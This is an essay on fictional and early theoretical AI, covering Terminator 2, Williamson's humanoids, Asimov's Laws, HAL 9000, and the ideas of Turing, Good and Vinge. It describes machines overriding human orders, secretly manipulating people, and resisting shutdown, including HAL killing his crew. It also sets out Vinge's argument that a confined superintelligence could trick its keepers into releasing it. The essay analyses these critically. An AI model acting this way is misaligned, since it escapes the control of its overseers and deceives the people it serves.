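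For *Terminator 2*, Cameron wanted to reverse the audience's feelings about the Terminator. He told the screenwriting teacher Syd Field that the first one was hardly a character, more like a tidal wave or a heart attack, and that this time he hoped to make audiences "cry for a machine" (Field, *James Cameron Terminator 2*). So Arnold Schwarzenegger returns as the same model of Terminator, but this one must protect John from the T-1000, a more advanced, shape-changing machine that Skynet has sent to murder him.

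The protector must also obey John, who discovers this by accident. He tests its obedience on two strangers who have come to help him, and has to knock its gun aside when it is about to shoot one of them. He then forbids it to kill anyone. When it asks why, John, who is ten, can't think of a reason and tells it that it just can't.

The Terminator follows John Connor's order not to kill people very literally. It swears not to kill anyone, then promptly shoots a hospital guard in both legs and remarks that he will live. In the raid on Cyberdyne, it sprays a row of police cars with bullets and, according to the script in ST News' *Terminator II*, "with his superb aim, hits no one". The order is about as good as a ten-year-old could manage and saves many lives, but it doesn't forbid crippling people.

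Sarah, watching the machine play with her son, reflects that it will never leave him, never hit him and never be too busy for him, and that of all the men who might have been his father it is the only one who measures up. The persistence that makes it a good guardian also made its predecessor frightening. Reese warned her in 1984 that a Terminator "absolutely will not stop". Only the choice of mission has changed, so the Terminator's goodness depends on the resistance having reprogrammed it. Mike's loyalty in Heinlein's novel has the same weakness, since Mike serves whoever befriends him first.

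Cameron hints that the Terminator becomes better than a weapon in the right hands. In a scene he cut from the cinema version and later restored, the Terminator explains that Skynet sets its machines' processors so that they can't learn when it sends them out alone. Sarah and John open its head and change the setting. Skynet turned on its own makers after learning too fast, and it evidently restricts its machines to stop them from doing the same.

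### Choice and the ending of *Terminator 2*

The events of *The Terminator* don't support John's message to his mother that "the future is not set". Reese's journey to the past produces the future he came from, and in the last scene Sarah drives towards a war she knows is coming. In *Terminator vs. Terminator*, written in 1991, Brians (1995) described seeing the film with a young audience that cheered for the Terminator. He considered it a survivalist fantasy in which nuclear war is certain and the sensible response is to learn to shoot. He linked this to an old American habit of treating nuclear war, like death, as something inevitable that nobody need feel responsible for.

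*Terminator 2* pleased him far more, because its characters try to prevent the war. Sarah sets out to murder Miles Dyson, the Cyberdyne scientist whose chip will lead to Skynet, but can't do it. Cameron told Field that he wanted Sarah to turn into a Terminator while the machine turned into a human being. She stops herself from killing, whereas John had to order the machine not to kill. The Terminator then peels the flesh off its arm to show Dyson the metal underneath, which is stronger evidence than most inventors get when they are warned about their work. Dyson listens to what his work will do and helps to destroy it, taking an axe to the prototype. Police shoot him in the laboratory, and he dies holding the detonator until everyone else has had time to get out.

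Brians objects that this is the oldest cliché in bad science fiction, the one scientist whose removal saves the world. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb without the Americans who had built the first, and destroying Dyson's laboratory wouldn't stop somebody else from having the same idea. The film's plot partly meets this objection, because Dyson was copying an arm and a chip from the future that nobody else had, and losing them would at least cause a long delay. Later films are closer to Brians's view. In *Terminator 3* (2003) the war has only been postponed, and in *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019) Skynet never exists but another military AI, Legion, does the same thing.

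After the T-1000 falls into a vat of molten steel, one chip from the future remains, inside the protector's head. The protector tells Sarah and John that it must be destroyed too. John, in tears, orders it to stay, and for once it disobeys him. It can't destroy itself, so it asks Sarah to lower it into the steel. Before she does, it tells John that it now knows why people cry.

The scene can be read as the machine making a free choice, and Cameron plainly hoped that people would take it that way. But the Terminator's mission also explains its decision, less sentimentally. It has to protect John, and a surviving chip could bring back the war that threatens him. A machine has an instrumental reason to preserve itself only while doing so helps it achieve its goal. Here survival would endanger that goal, so the reasoning that might have led Skynet to fight its operators leads the Terminator to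 destroy itself.

On either reading, the Terminator puts John's safety above his orders. Colossus would also say that it overrules people for their own good, but it does so to hold on to power, while the Terminator does so to destroy itself, the last piece of Skynet.

Cameron filmed but cut an epilogue set in 2029, in which the war never came and an elderly Sarah watches John, now a senator, play with his daughter in a park. The released film ends on a dark road, with Sarah saying that the future is unknown and that she faces it with hope for the first time.

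## Machines that do harm by following instructions: Williamson, Asimov and HAL 9000

John Connor orders his Terminator not to kill anyone, but the order still allows it to shoot people in the legs. Earlier writers had built whole stories on worse gaps in instructions, stories in which a machine ruins people's lives by doing what it was told. Calling such machines benevolent or hostile explains little, because the harm comes from the order.

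### The humanoids

The American writer Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands" in the July 1947 issue of Campbell's magazine, Astounding Science Fiction. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in a small town. One afternoon he finds a new shop run by small, graceful black robots who already know his name. They call themselves humanoids, and a single great brain on a distant planet, Wing IV, controls them all. Their Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". They offer every home a free trial, and ask people to sign over their property in exchange for being looked after.

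The humanoids take over the town without fighting anyone. When Underhill refuses to sign, one of them tells him he has no choice, since human enterprise is no longer necessary. His bank, impressed by the humanoids' large deposit, calls in his loans. When he drives through a red light in a rage, the humanoid that stops him explains, instead of fining him, that driving is "much too dangerous for human beings" and that every car will soon have a humanoid at the wheel.

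According to *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006), the humanoids forbid Underhill's wife to cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, and to read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who keep resisting.

Underhill's lodger, an old man called Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. The two men try to destroy the brain on Wing IV with a beam, but they fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up happy and remembers nothing of his past. One of them drives Underhill home, and he sits in the car with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

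Alignment is AI researchers' term for getting a machine to pursue what its makers or users intend. Sledge failed at it, although he meant well and his machines work perfectly. Under his directive they must serve, obey and guard people, but these duties can conflict, and the directive doesn't rank them. In practice, the humanoids always put guarding ahead of obeying. When Underhill tells one that he prefers to run his own business and take care of himself, it replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive.

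The guarding also has no limit. Suppose a drive in the country is worth b to Underhill's wife and carries a small probability p of an injury that would do her harm h. Somebody who cared about her would let her go whenever b is greater than p × h. The directive covers harm but not what she gains by taking a risk, so the humanoids in effect set b at zero and rule out any trip with any risk, even a one-in-a-million chance of an accident. The process continues even after the worst dangers have gone. When nobody drives, kitchen knives become the biggest danger left, and when nobody cooks, sad novels move up the list.

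The humanoids say they exist to increase people's happiness as well as their safety, but they treat happiness as a condition of the brain. If their supervision makes a man miserable, they can stop supervising him, which would expose him to danger, or alter his brain until he no longer minds. Surgery keeps him both safe and happy, so it fits the directive better. The founders of Clarke's Diaspar did something similar to their citizens in advance, and in both stories people's contentment is little evidence that they are treated well.

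Nobody can correct the mistake, because Sledge designed the humanoids so that no one could ever exploit them. He did this after his discovery of a new physical force led to a war that destroyed his planet. The directive doesn't tell the humanoids to protect themselves, but Stoddard points out that they do so anyway, since they couldn't serve or guard anyone if they were gone. Colossus shows the same instrumental self-preservation.

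Sledge could have put obedience first. People could then have told the humanoids to stop, but a general could also have told them to fight. Given what had happened to his planet, it is easy to understand why he decided against it.

### Where Williamson got the idea

Williamson told the critic McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people afraid that well-meant inventions might lead to disaster. He had also abandoned a story about an astronaut whose robot companion was physically superior to him in every way. His notes for the new story gave its theme as "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

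Much later Williamson noticed a more personal source. He had spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, in a house with a mud floor and curtains instead of a door. His mother was afraid of scorpions, mountain lions and kidnappers, and she kept him in a crib long after he needed to crawl. He said this left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection" from people he couldn't hate because he loved them. The scorpions were a real danger and the crib was a sensible precaution for a while, but children outgrow the need for that kind of protection, and the humanoids' directive has no provision for ending it.

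Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, reads the story as a reply to Isaac Asimov, whose obedient robots had been appearing in the same magazine for years. Williamson very probably knew those stories, but he didn't mention them when he told McCaffery about the origins of his own. Stoddard also sees the humanoids as a picture of the socialist state, which takes over every business for the public good, and the way they acquire property fits this well. Williamson's own view was broader. He agreed with McCaffery's suggestion that the humanoids could stand for any protection that becomes constricting, even a seat belt, and also told him that total freedom can be as destructive as total control.

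The sequel, *The Humanoids* (1949), is more hopeful and less clear. Campbell was interested in telepathy and similar powers, and suggested that people might use them to defeat the robots. Williamson had meant the humanoids to learn these powers themselves and brainwash everyone into thinking they were happy, and the published ending falls somewhere between the two. He said that perhaps fifty newspapers reviewed the book and no two reviewers understood the ending the same way. Kirkus Reviews calls both stories classics and credits the original with "remorseless logic". Williamson called the original his favourite of his own works.

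### Asimov's Three Laws

Asimov was twenty when he and Campbell worked out the Three Laws of Robotics in December 1940. He first stated them in full in "Runaround", which *Astounding* published in March 1942. In substance they are:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless doing so would break either of the other two.

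Unlike Sledge's directive, Asimov's Laws have an order of priority. But Asimov didn't offer them as a finished solution, and *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* in The New Atlantis points out that he got his plots from their loopholes and contradictions.

In "Runaround", two engineers on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to stay alive. They give the order casually, and the makers have strengthened Speedy's Third Law because the robot was expensive. Speedy advances towards the selenium pool until the danger there pushes it back as hard as the order pulls it forward. It then circles the pool, talking nonsense as if drunk. Asimov gives no formula, but a simple one reproduces the effect. If the order pulls with constant strength O, and the danger pushes with strength D/r at a distance r from the pool, the two balance at r = D/O. When the engineers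 try to drive Speedy home by adding to the danger, D rises and Speedy settles into a wider circle. Finally, one of them walks out into the deadly sunlight, and Speedy runs to save him because the First Law outranks the other two.

"Little Lost Robot" appeared in *Astounding* in March 1947, four months before "With Folded Hands", and also begins with robots that protect people too much. Researchers have to work briefly near radiation that would hurt them only after a long exposure, but their robots keep dragging them away. The managers order some robots whose First Law forbids them to injure people but doesn't require them to prevent harm. Asimov's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, is horrified, because such a robot could kill a man by dropping a heavy weight above him. Letting go would not break the law, since the robot would know it could catch the weight in time, but once the weight was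 falling, nothing would oblige the robot to catch it.

Other stories depend on how robots interpret the words in their instructions. The robot in "Liar!" (1941) can read minds, and it tells people whatever they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. It falsely tells Calvin that a colleague loves her, and she takes revenge by showing it that both speaking and staying silent will hurt somebody, which makes its mind collapse. In ". . . That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), two robots have to decide which human beings most deserve obedience, and conclude that they themselves do.

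The New Atlantis reports four kinds of objection to the Laws collected by the AI theorist J. Storrs Hall. Armies and businesses may not want robots that follow the Laws, the world may be too complicated for them, robots may extend them from protecting individuals to protecting humanity, and the Laws may be unfair to the robots. The novelist Vernor Vinge added that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

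Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, objects that the Laws are meant to restrain a machine that would rather do something else. He would prefer to build one that wants to be friendly. That seems the better aim, but his objection fits the robot in "Little Lost Robot" much better than it fits Speedy, who isn't looking for a loophole, or the mind-reader, who lies out of kindness. A machine that sincerely wanted to protect people could still get stuck or misunderstand what harms them.

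The New Atlantis makes a similar point with a robot babysitter. A child asks it for ice cream, which is bad for children in large amounts, but so is a diet with too little fat, and refusing may make the child very sad. A child who wants to climb a tree poses a harder problem, since taking risks may be part of growing up. The essay concludes that the robot would have to settle open questions in medicine, psychology and law before it could guarantee the child's wellbeing. Perhaps it would, but human babysitters don't guarantee anything. They make a reasonable guess, and the parents complain if they get it wrong. Williamson's humanoids ignore complaints, which seems a worse fault than their poor definition of harm.

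### "The Evitable Conflict"

The last story in Asimov's *I, Robot*, "The Evitable Conflict", appeared in *Astounding* in June 1950. It is set in 2052, when four great computers called Machines plan the economies of the world's four regions. They obey the Three Laws, and war and want have practically disappeared. But small things have begun to go wrong, such as a canal project falling behind schedule and a steel company making too much steel. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, finds that the people who suffer are linked to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful men who oppose the Machines. He suspects them of disobeying the Machines' instructions to discredit them, and he wants to ban the Society.

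Calvin tells Byerley that disobedience cannot fool the Machines, because they would allow for it in their next calculation. The Machines have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they are making deliberate errors that make their opponents lose money and influence. They have widened the First Law to forbid harm to humanity rather than to any one human being. They keep this secret because people would be hurt to learn that they no longer control their own future. Byerley is horrified, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

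There is a good case for Calvin's view. The Machines have given people peace and prosperity and damaged only a few executives' careers, whereas Colossus kills thousands of people and brings only peace. Calvin also argues that humanity never controlled its future, which always depended on the climate, economic forces and war, and on this view people are better off under the Machines' control.

However, people can study an economic slump and learn to prevent the next one, which they cannot do with a ruler that anticipates their efforts and arranges for them to fail. Calvin's argument shows that people had less control than they thought, but the Machines have taken away their chance of gaining more.

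The widened law is also much more dangerous than the old one. The original First Law forbids a robot to hurt one person to help a thousand, but the Machines may hurt anyone, however badly, if they calculate that humanity will gain. They cause little harm in the story because their aims require no more. The humanoids already have a smaller exception of this kind, since one tells Underhill that they cannot injure anybody "unless to prevent greater injury to another".

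Stoddard objects to how Asimov treats the Society for Humanity. Its members want to make their own economic decisions, and the story in effect defines them as parasites whom the Machines may humanely neutralise. They say that machines are taking over the world, which in this story has already happened, so the Machines are suppressing the people with the most accurate view of them.

The Machines' secrecy makes this worse. Calvin trusts them because she trusts the First Law, and nothing they did could show her she was mistaken. A Machine that only wanted to keep its position would also make small errors that happened to ruin its enemies, and would also keep quiet about them. If the Machines published what they were doing, people could at least compare the results with the promises. Sparing people's pride is a poor reason to deny them that. Since nobody can check whether the Machines are as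 good as Calvin believes, Byerley's horror seems the sounder reaction.

Stoddard finds it striking that the humanoids and Asimov's robots follow nearly the same rules with opposite results. The results differ mostly because the machines count different things as harm. The humanoids ignore the frustration of a woman who is not allowed to cook, while Asimov's Machines rule in secret to avoid hurting people's feelings. Neither set of rules specifies which view of harm is correct, so each author chose the one his story needed.

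### HAL 9000

HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship *Discovery* in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Stanley Kubrick and Clarke developed the story together, and Kubrick's film opened in April 1968, a few months before Clarke's novel. Two astronauts, David Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake on the voyage, while three others hibernate. HAL talks with the two men and plays chess. He then reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part and start to doubt him.

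In the film, Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a small pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but he reads their lips through the window. He kills Poole outside the ship, switches off the hibernating astronauts' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in, saying the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it". Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and removes HAL's memory piece by piece. A recorded message then reveals that the ship is following a signal from an alien object found on the Moon, and that HAL was the only one on board who knew.

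Kubrick never explains in the film why HAL goes wrong. The threat of disconnection is enough to explain the killings, since a disconnected computer can't complete the mission, but it doesn't explain the false report, which comes before anyone has thought of disconnecting him. Kubrick leaves a clue just before the report, when HAL tells Bowman there is something odd about the mission and seems to want to talk about it. Bowman assumes this is a psychological test. But a viewer could equally well decide that HAL has broken down, or is too proud to admit a mistake.

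Clarke's novel explains that HAL's makers built him to report information accurately, but his superiors then ordered him to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. He can't do both, and the strain leads to the false report. He reasons that if the crew were dead, he would no longer have to lie to them. In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, confirms this diagnosis.

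HAL's solution, killing the crew, is monstrous but logically sound. He must not deceive any crew member or reveal the secret to them. As long as someone can ask him questions, he risks breaking one of these orders. With no crew, he can't break either, because there is no one to deceive or tell. Apparently, nothing in his orders gave the crew's lives priority over the rest.

An early draft did include such a rule. In it, the computer is a robot called Socrates, which cites Asimov's First Law when it refuses its designer's order to turn off the oxygen of two sleeping men. In a later draft, a computer called Athena won't let Bowman leave the ship to recover a drifting antenna, because "Directive 15" forbids leaving her unattended. By the time he has reprogrammed her, the antenna has drifted further away. Clarke and Kubrick were evidently thinking about harmful instructions well before they settled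 on HAL's.

A simpler safeguard would have been to let HAL tell somebody that his orders conflicted. *2010* supports this, at least within Clarke's fiction. Chandra tells the repaired HAL the truth, that the ship will be destroyed if he helps the astronauts escape, and HAL helps them anyway.

Kubrick consulted more than fifty organisations on the film, including IBM, which agreed to be associated with it so long as nobody could blame IBM equipment for the ship's failures. Marvin Minsky, who helped to found the study of artificial intelligence at MIT, advised on HAL, as did the British statistician I. J. Good. Many researchers then thought machines like HAL were only a few decades away, and in 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. Expert opinion therefore made HAL's abilities more credible, but the changing drafts suggest that the writers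 invented his breakdown, so the film's scientific reputation is no reason to treat the breakdown as a forecast.

### Bad intent, bad instructions and conflicting instructions

A machine has bad intent if it wants something harmful that nobody asked it to want, as Ellison's AM does. It has bad instructions if it does harm by carrying out what its makers or users told it to do, as the humanoids do. It has conflicting instructions, as HAL does, if it could safely follow each one alone but can't follow them all and has no safe way to choose between them. The humanoids' orders also clash, but the humanoids have no difficulty ranking guarding above obeying, so their problem is a bad ranking.

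| Machine | Source of the harm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The altered Robots in *R.U.R.* | Bad intent | Their leader, Radius, wants to be master over people |
| The computer in Brown's "Answer" | Bad intent | It kills a man to stay switched on |
| The Mad Mind | Bad intent | It hates matter |
| Ma'adh | Bad intent | He decides for himself that humanity should die |
| AM | Bad intent | It tortures people out of hatred |
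| The Berserkers | Bad instructions | They still obey an order to destroy all life |
| Dick's claws | Bad instructions | People told them to kill and let them improve |
| Colossus | Bad instructions | Its order to prevent war sets no limit on the means |
| The humanoids | Bad instructions | Their order to prevent harm sets no limit on the means |
| The Terminators | Bad instructions | They carry out whatever mission Skynet or the resistance gives them |
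| Diaspar's Central Computer | Bad instructions, if it does harm | It keeps to the founders' plan for a contented, closed city |
| Asimov's Machines | Bad instructions, if they do harm | They stretch a law about people into a law about humanity |
| Speedy and the mind-reading robot | Conflicting instructions | One gets stuck and the other breaks down |
| HAL 9000 | Conflicting instructions | He must be honest and must keep a secret |
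| Skynet | Unclear | It may be defending itself or carrying out its orders |
| Forster's Machine | None of these | It wears out and nobody can repair it |
| Clarke's telephone network | None of these | It causes chaos as a baby might |
| Mike | None of these | He shares his friends' war and fights it for them |
| The Culture's Minds | None of these | They manipulate people for ends they think good |

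Campbell's machines and Vanamonde do people no deliberate harm, so the question hardly arises for them.

Mike is an awkward case because people chose the targets with him. A machine can follow clear instructions exactly and still kill people, if that is what its users want. Better wording would not have saved the sightseers killed by his rocks.

Bad intent can also be hard to separate from bad instructions, because what a machine wants depends partly on how it was built. AM's makers built it only for war, so they are partly to blame for its hatred. A rough test is whether the makers would recognise their own order in what the machine is doing. Sledge would recognise his at once, and so would the builders of Colossus, however much they regretted it, but nobody ordered AM to torture its prisoners.

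Skynet remains unclear because the films never state its orders, so a viewer can't tell whether better ones would have prevented the war.

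## From fiction to transhumanism: the intelligence explosion and the singularity

While novelists were inventing these machines, a few mathematicians tried to work out what real ones might do. Some of them had read the novels, and their ideas later became central to transhumanism. The movement's ideas resemble science fiction in many ways, but the resemblances alone don't show that the whole movement came from it.

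### A test for influence

It is fair to say that a story influenced a thinker only if the thinker names it or another document, such as a memoir or a bibliography, shows that the thinker knew it. Resemblance alone is not enough. Butler's readers assumed that he had copied *The Coming Race*, but he had nearly finished *Erewhon* before he heard of it. Moylan attributed a conflict in Clarke's writing to the Cold War, but Clarke had written it before the Cold War began.

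The test will miss some real influences, because people forget what they read as children and a scientist may be reluctant to admit that an idea came from a science fiction magazine. Passing the test doesn't prove influence either, since a writer may mention a novel only to illustrate an idea he already had.

### Turing and *Erewhon*

In a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Alan Turing asked his listeners to suppose that thinking machines were possible. He said such machines would soon outstrip us, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, and he referred his listeners to *Erewhon*.

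Turing's paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) also lists Butler's chapters on machines in its bibliography. His mother wrote in her memoir that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon*, and that it possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. His fondness for the book is well attested, but its influence on his thinking about machines was only her guess.

Turing took from Butler the idea that machines might become something like a species and overtake ours, but left out the war in which the Erewhonians destroy their machines. His own proposal for making a machine intelligent was to build a simple "child" machine and educate it. The teacher's judgement would take the place of natural selection and work faster.

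Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant the ending, just as Butler's readers had trouble telling how serious he was. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff". Others read it as satire of intellectuals, whom Turing expected to oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. But in a radio broadcast the same year he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". He added that even if we could keep the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, we would feel greatly humbled. He seems to me to have been joking about the intellectuals and serious about the machines.

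### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who later advised Kubrick on HAL, worked with Turing as a codebreaker during the war. In a history of ideas about the risks of AI, Muehlhauser (2012) lists both men as forerunners. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the printed version of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, Good (1959) imagined a machine costing about 100 million dollars that was good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work.

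Good thought this might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it. He therefore wanted their makers to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Eleven years earlier, Williamson had published "With Folded Hands", a story about machines with almost exactly that aim. There is no evidence that Good had read it.

He also expected the world to pass quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many, because he thought that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was close to a critical size. He wanted more research on imitating intelligence with ordinary computers, partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that the first really useful artificial brain would take twenty years to develop, with a range of about thirteen to thirty.

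History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the idea to 1965, when Good published his best-known paper. The lecture is older, and in the paper he refers back to a book review he wrote in 1951, the year of Turing's talk. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its usual form:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
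2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. His argument is persuasive up to the third step, but he gives no reason to think that each improvement will come as easily as the last. A machine that can design a better one may do so slowly, or find only a small improvement.

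Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He described one story, without giving its title or author, in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that even a selfish machine could keep improving itself by acquiring new equipment, without having to be replaced by a successor.

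There is evidence that science fiction in general influenced I. J. Good, but not that any particular work did. He may well have read Campbell's "The Last Evolution", in which machines redesign themselves overnight, but this is unconfirmed.

Good was more hopeful than most of the novelists. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times that, a "megakeynes", although "the sign is uncertain". He mentioned that the human race might become redundant, but most of the paper is about the brain and the theory of meaning. In an autobiographical note of 1998, which James Barrat quotes in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suspected that he should have written "extinction"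 instead of "survival" in his opening claim.

Good also influenced fiction. In the novel *2001*, Clarke explains that HAL's brain was possible because Minsky and Good had shown in the 1980s how neural networks could be grown automatically.

### The story that Vinge could not write

Vernor Vinge, an American novelist who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, gave the idea its present name, the singularity. One of his first stories, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), is about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked to a computer. The obvious sequel was a story about the first human with such a link. When Vinge tried something of the kind, Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story.

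Vinge described the rejection in a note to his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987). A writer can extrapolate from present technology until a character becomes far more intelligent than the writer, and then has no idea what that character would do. Vinge compared this to a singularity, the mathematical term for a point where a formula stops giving sensible answers. He thought human history would reach such a point when people created minds greater than their own.

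His novels partly work around the problem. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), a few people emerge from a device that stops time to find that everyone else has gone, and they never learn where. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics vary across the galaxy. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* explains that minds can become godlike only at the outer edge, while Earth lies in a slow zone where even AI is limited. This leaves most of the galaxy free for adventures that a human reader can follow.

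### Vinge's argument

Vinge (1993) turned the novelist's difficulty into a forecast in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay written for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, a large network might wake up, people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Most of these depend on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

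Vinge next argues that progress would speed up. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tries things out in the real world. People can try them out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A greater mind would be faster still, including at creating even greater minds. Developments that people expected in a million years might come within a century. Our old models would then no longer apply, and Vinge calls this point the singularity. He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching singularity in history, though Vinge thinks he had only ordinary progress in mind.

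Vinge then says he thinks nobody could stop the singularity. He argues that any advance in automation gives such an advantage in business, war and even art that a law against it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. His example of such a law is the commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* against making a machine "in the likeness of the human mind". The argument depends on how great the advantage is. Most countries have kept to their bans on cloning human beings, but cloning gives no military advantage.

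If nobody can prevent superhuman machines, people might still confine them, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed, so that others could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to free them. The masters could refuse any advice they didn't fully understand, but the prisoner would then be much less useful. Confinement would work best for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check.

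This prisoner is only a fast thinker, which Vinge calls weak superhumanity. He expects strong superhumanity to be stranger, and as far beyond human minds as ours are beyond a dog's. He doubts that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight.

The remaining safeguard Vinge considers is to build rules into the machine, such as Asimov's Laws. He thinks effective rules would make a machine less capable, so he expects human competition to favour the unrestricted and more dangerous models. Perfect rules would close the loopholes in Asimov's plots but would not solve this problem. The objection is much weaker if good rules barely reduce a machine's ability, or if one builder is far enough ahead to accept the reduction.

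Vinge had hoped that improving human beings would prove safer than building machines, but he ends up unsure. Improving people might create "a rather sinister elite" whose minds had evolved for deadly competition, while a machine made from scratch might be kinder. He thinks humanity could become physically extinct and that there may be worse outcomes. Even in the best case, he doubts that people would remain themselves. A mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would eventually repeat itself, and one that kept growing would in time have little in common with the person it had been.

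Vinge also explains how he could be wrong. Single neurons may compute far more than most researchers supposed, in which case the computers of 1992 had as little as one ten-billionth of the brain's computing power. Hardware improvement would then level off, and no machine would ever wake up.

### What fiction does in Vinge's essay

Vinge suggests that science fiction writers "felt the first concrete impact" of the singularity. They write specific stories about what technology may do, and he says they increasingly found "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set such stories millions of years ahead, as Olaf Stapledon did in *Star Maker*, but now the wall blocked even stories about travel between the planets.

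Ten of the 32 entries in Vinge's list of sources are works of fiction, two of them his own. He uses *Dune* as an example of a ban, Asimov as an example of rules, and Greg Bear's "Blood Music" (1983), in which a scientist's engineered cells become intelligent, to show vast changes happening within hours. He could have made the same argument without any of these works, so they illustrate it more than they support it, and the argument owes more to the story he couldn't write.

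Neither Clarke nor Heinlein is on the list, although Vinge's network that wakes up is very close to the one in Clarke's "Dial F for Frankenstein". Resemblance is therefore not enough to show influence. Vinge instead cites Michael Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* to show that such an awakening could be a nightmare.

*Dune* raises a similar question about influence. Herbert calls the revolt that led to the ban the Butlerian Jihad, which Sci Phi Journal takes as an allusion to Samuel Butler. This is very likely, since the Erewhonians also fight a war over machines. But a name in a novel is weaker evidence than a statement by its author, so strictly the link from Butler to Herbert fails the test that the link from Herbert to Vinge passes.

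Vinge also quotes Good's argument at length, with a gap in the middle. The missing part includes Good's advice to take science fiction seriously.

### Vinge's readers

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998) gives the clearest testimony about Vinge's influence in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message he posted to fellow enthusiasts. He had grown up wanting to build his own planet and to wander through his favourite fantasy worlds as a mind inside a computer. When he read the sentence about the singularity on page 47 of a library copy of *True Names*, he thought first that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

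Vinge's commentary on a story, rather than a story itself, converted him. But the commentary appeared in a book of stories, and he probably wouldn't have come across it if he hadn't read science fiction.

The title novella of that book, *True Names* (1981), had admirers among computer scientists too. Its heroes are hackers who meet under disguised identities in a shared imaginary world. Their enemy, the Mailman, turns out to be an AI program that a military project designed to grow gradually in power. Janet Abbate, a historian of computing, collects tributes to the novella in *True Risks?*. The designers of Habitat, an early online game, named it as an inspiration and put Vinge's face on the game's money. Mark Pesce, a pioneer of virtual reality, wrote that he was among those who had dedicated their careers to realising Vinge's vision.

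Marvin Minsky gave a speech about Vinge's *True Names* at a science fiction awards banquet and then wrote an afterword for it. He expected programs that would understand what people wanted and write the necessary code themselves. He thought the "ultimate risk" would come when people designed programs to make themselves more powerful, as the Mailman was. The story led Minsky, a leading researcher, to discuss a danger of AI, though the idea that programs might one day write programs was not new to him.

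In his 2024 obituary *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Max More recalls reading *True Names* in 1987 and *Marooned in Realtime* in 1989. Between those readings, he and Tom Morrow founded the magazine *Extropy*, whose name they coined as the opposite of entropy, or disorder. More went on to write the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. He says that the novels fascinated him but not that they gave him the idea for the movement, though the dates would allow it. He later reprinted Vinge's 1993 essay in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

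More's wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More, interviewed Vinge in 1997. By then he sounded more cautious, calling the singularity "simply one of the more plausible scenarios". To explain why nobody could see past it, he said that Mark Twain, brought to 1997, would understand the modern world after a day or two of explanation, but a goldfish never would. More's one regret is that he didn't press Vinge to have his body frozen for possible revival.

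### Clarke, Heinlein and the transhumanists

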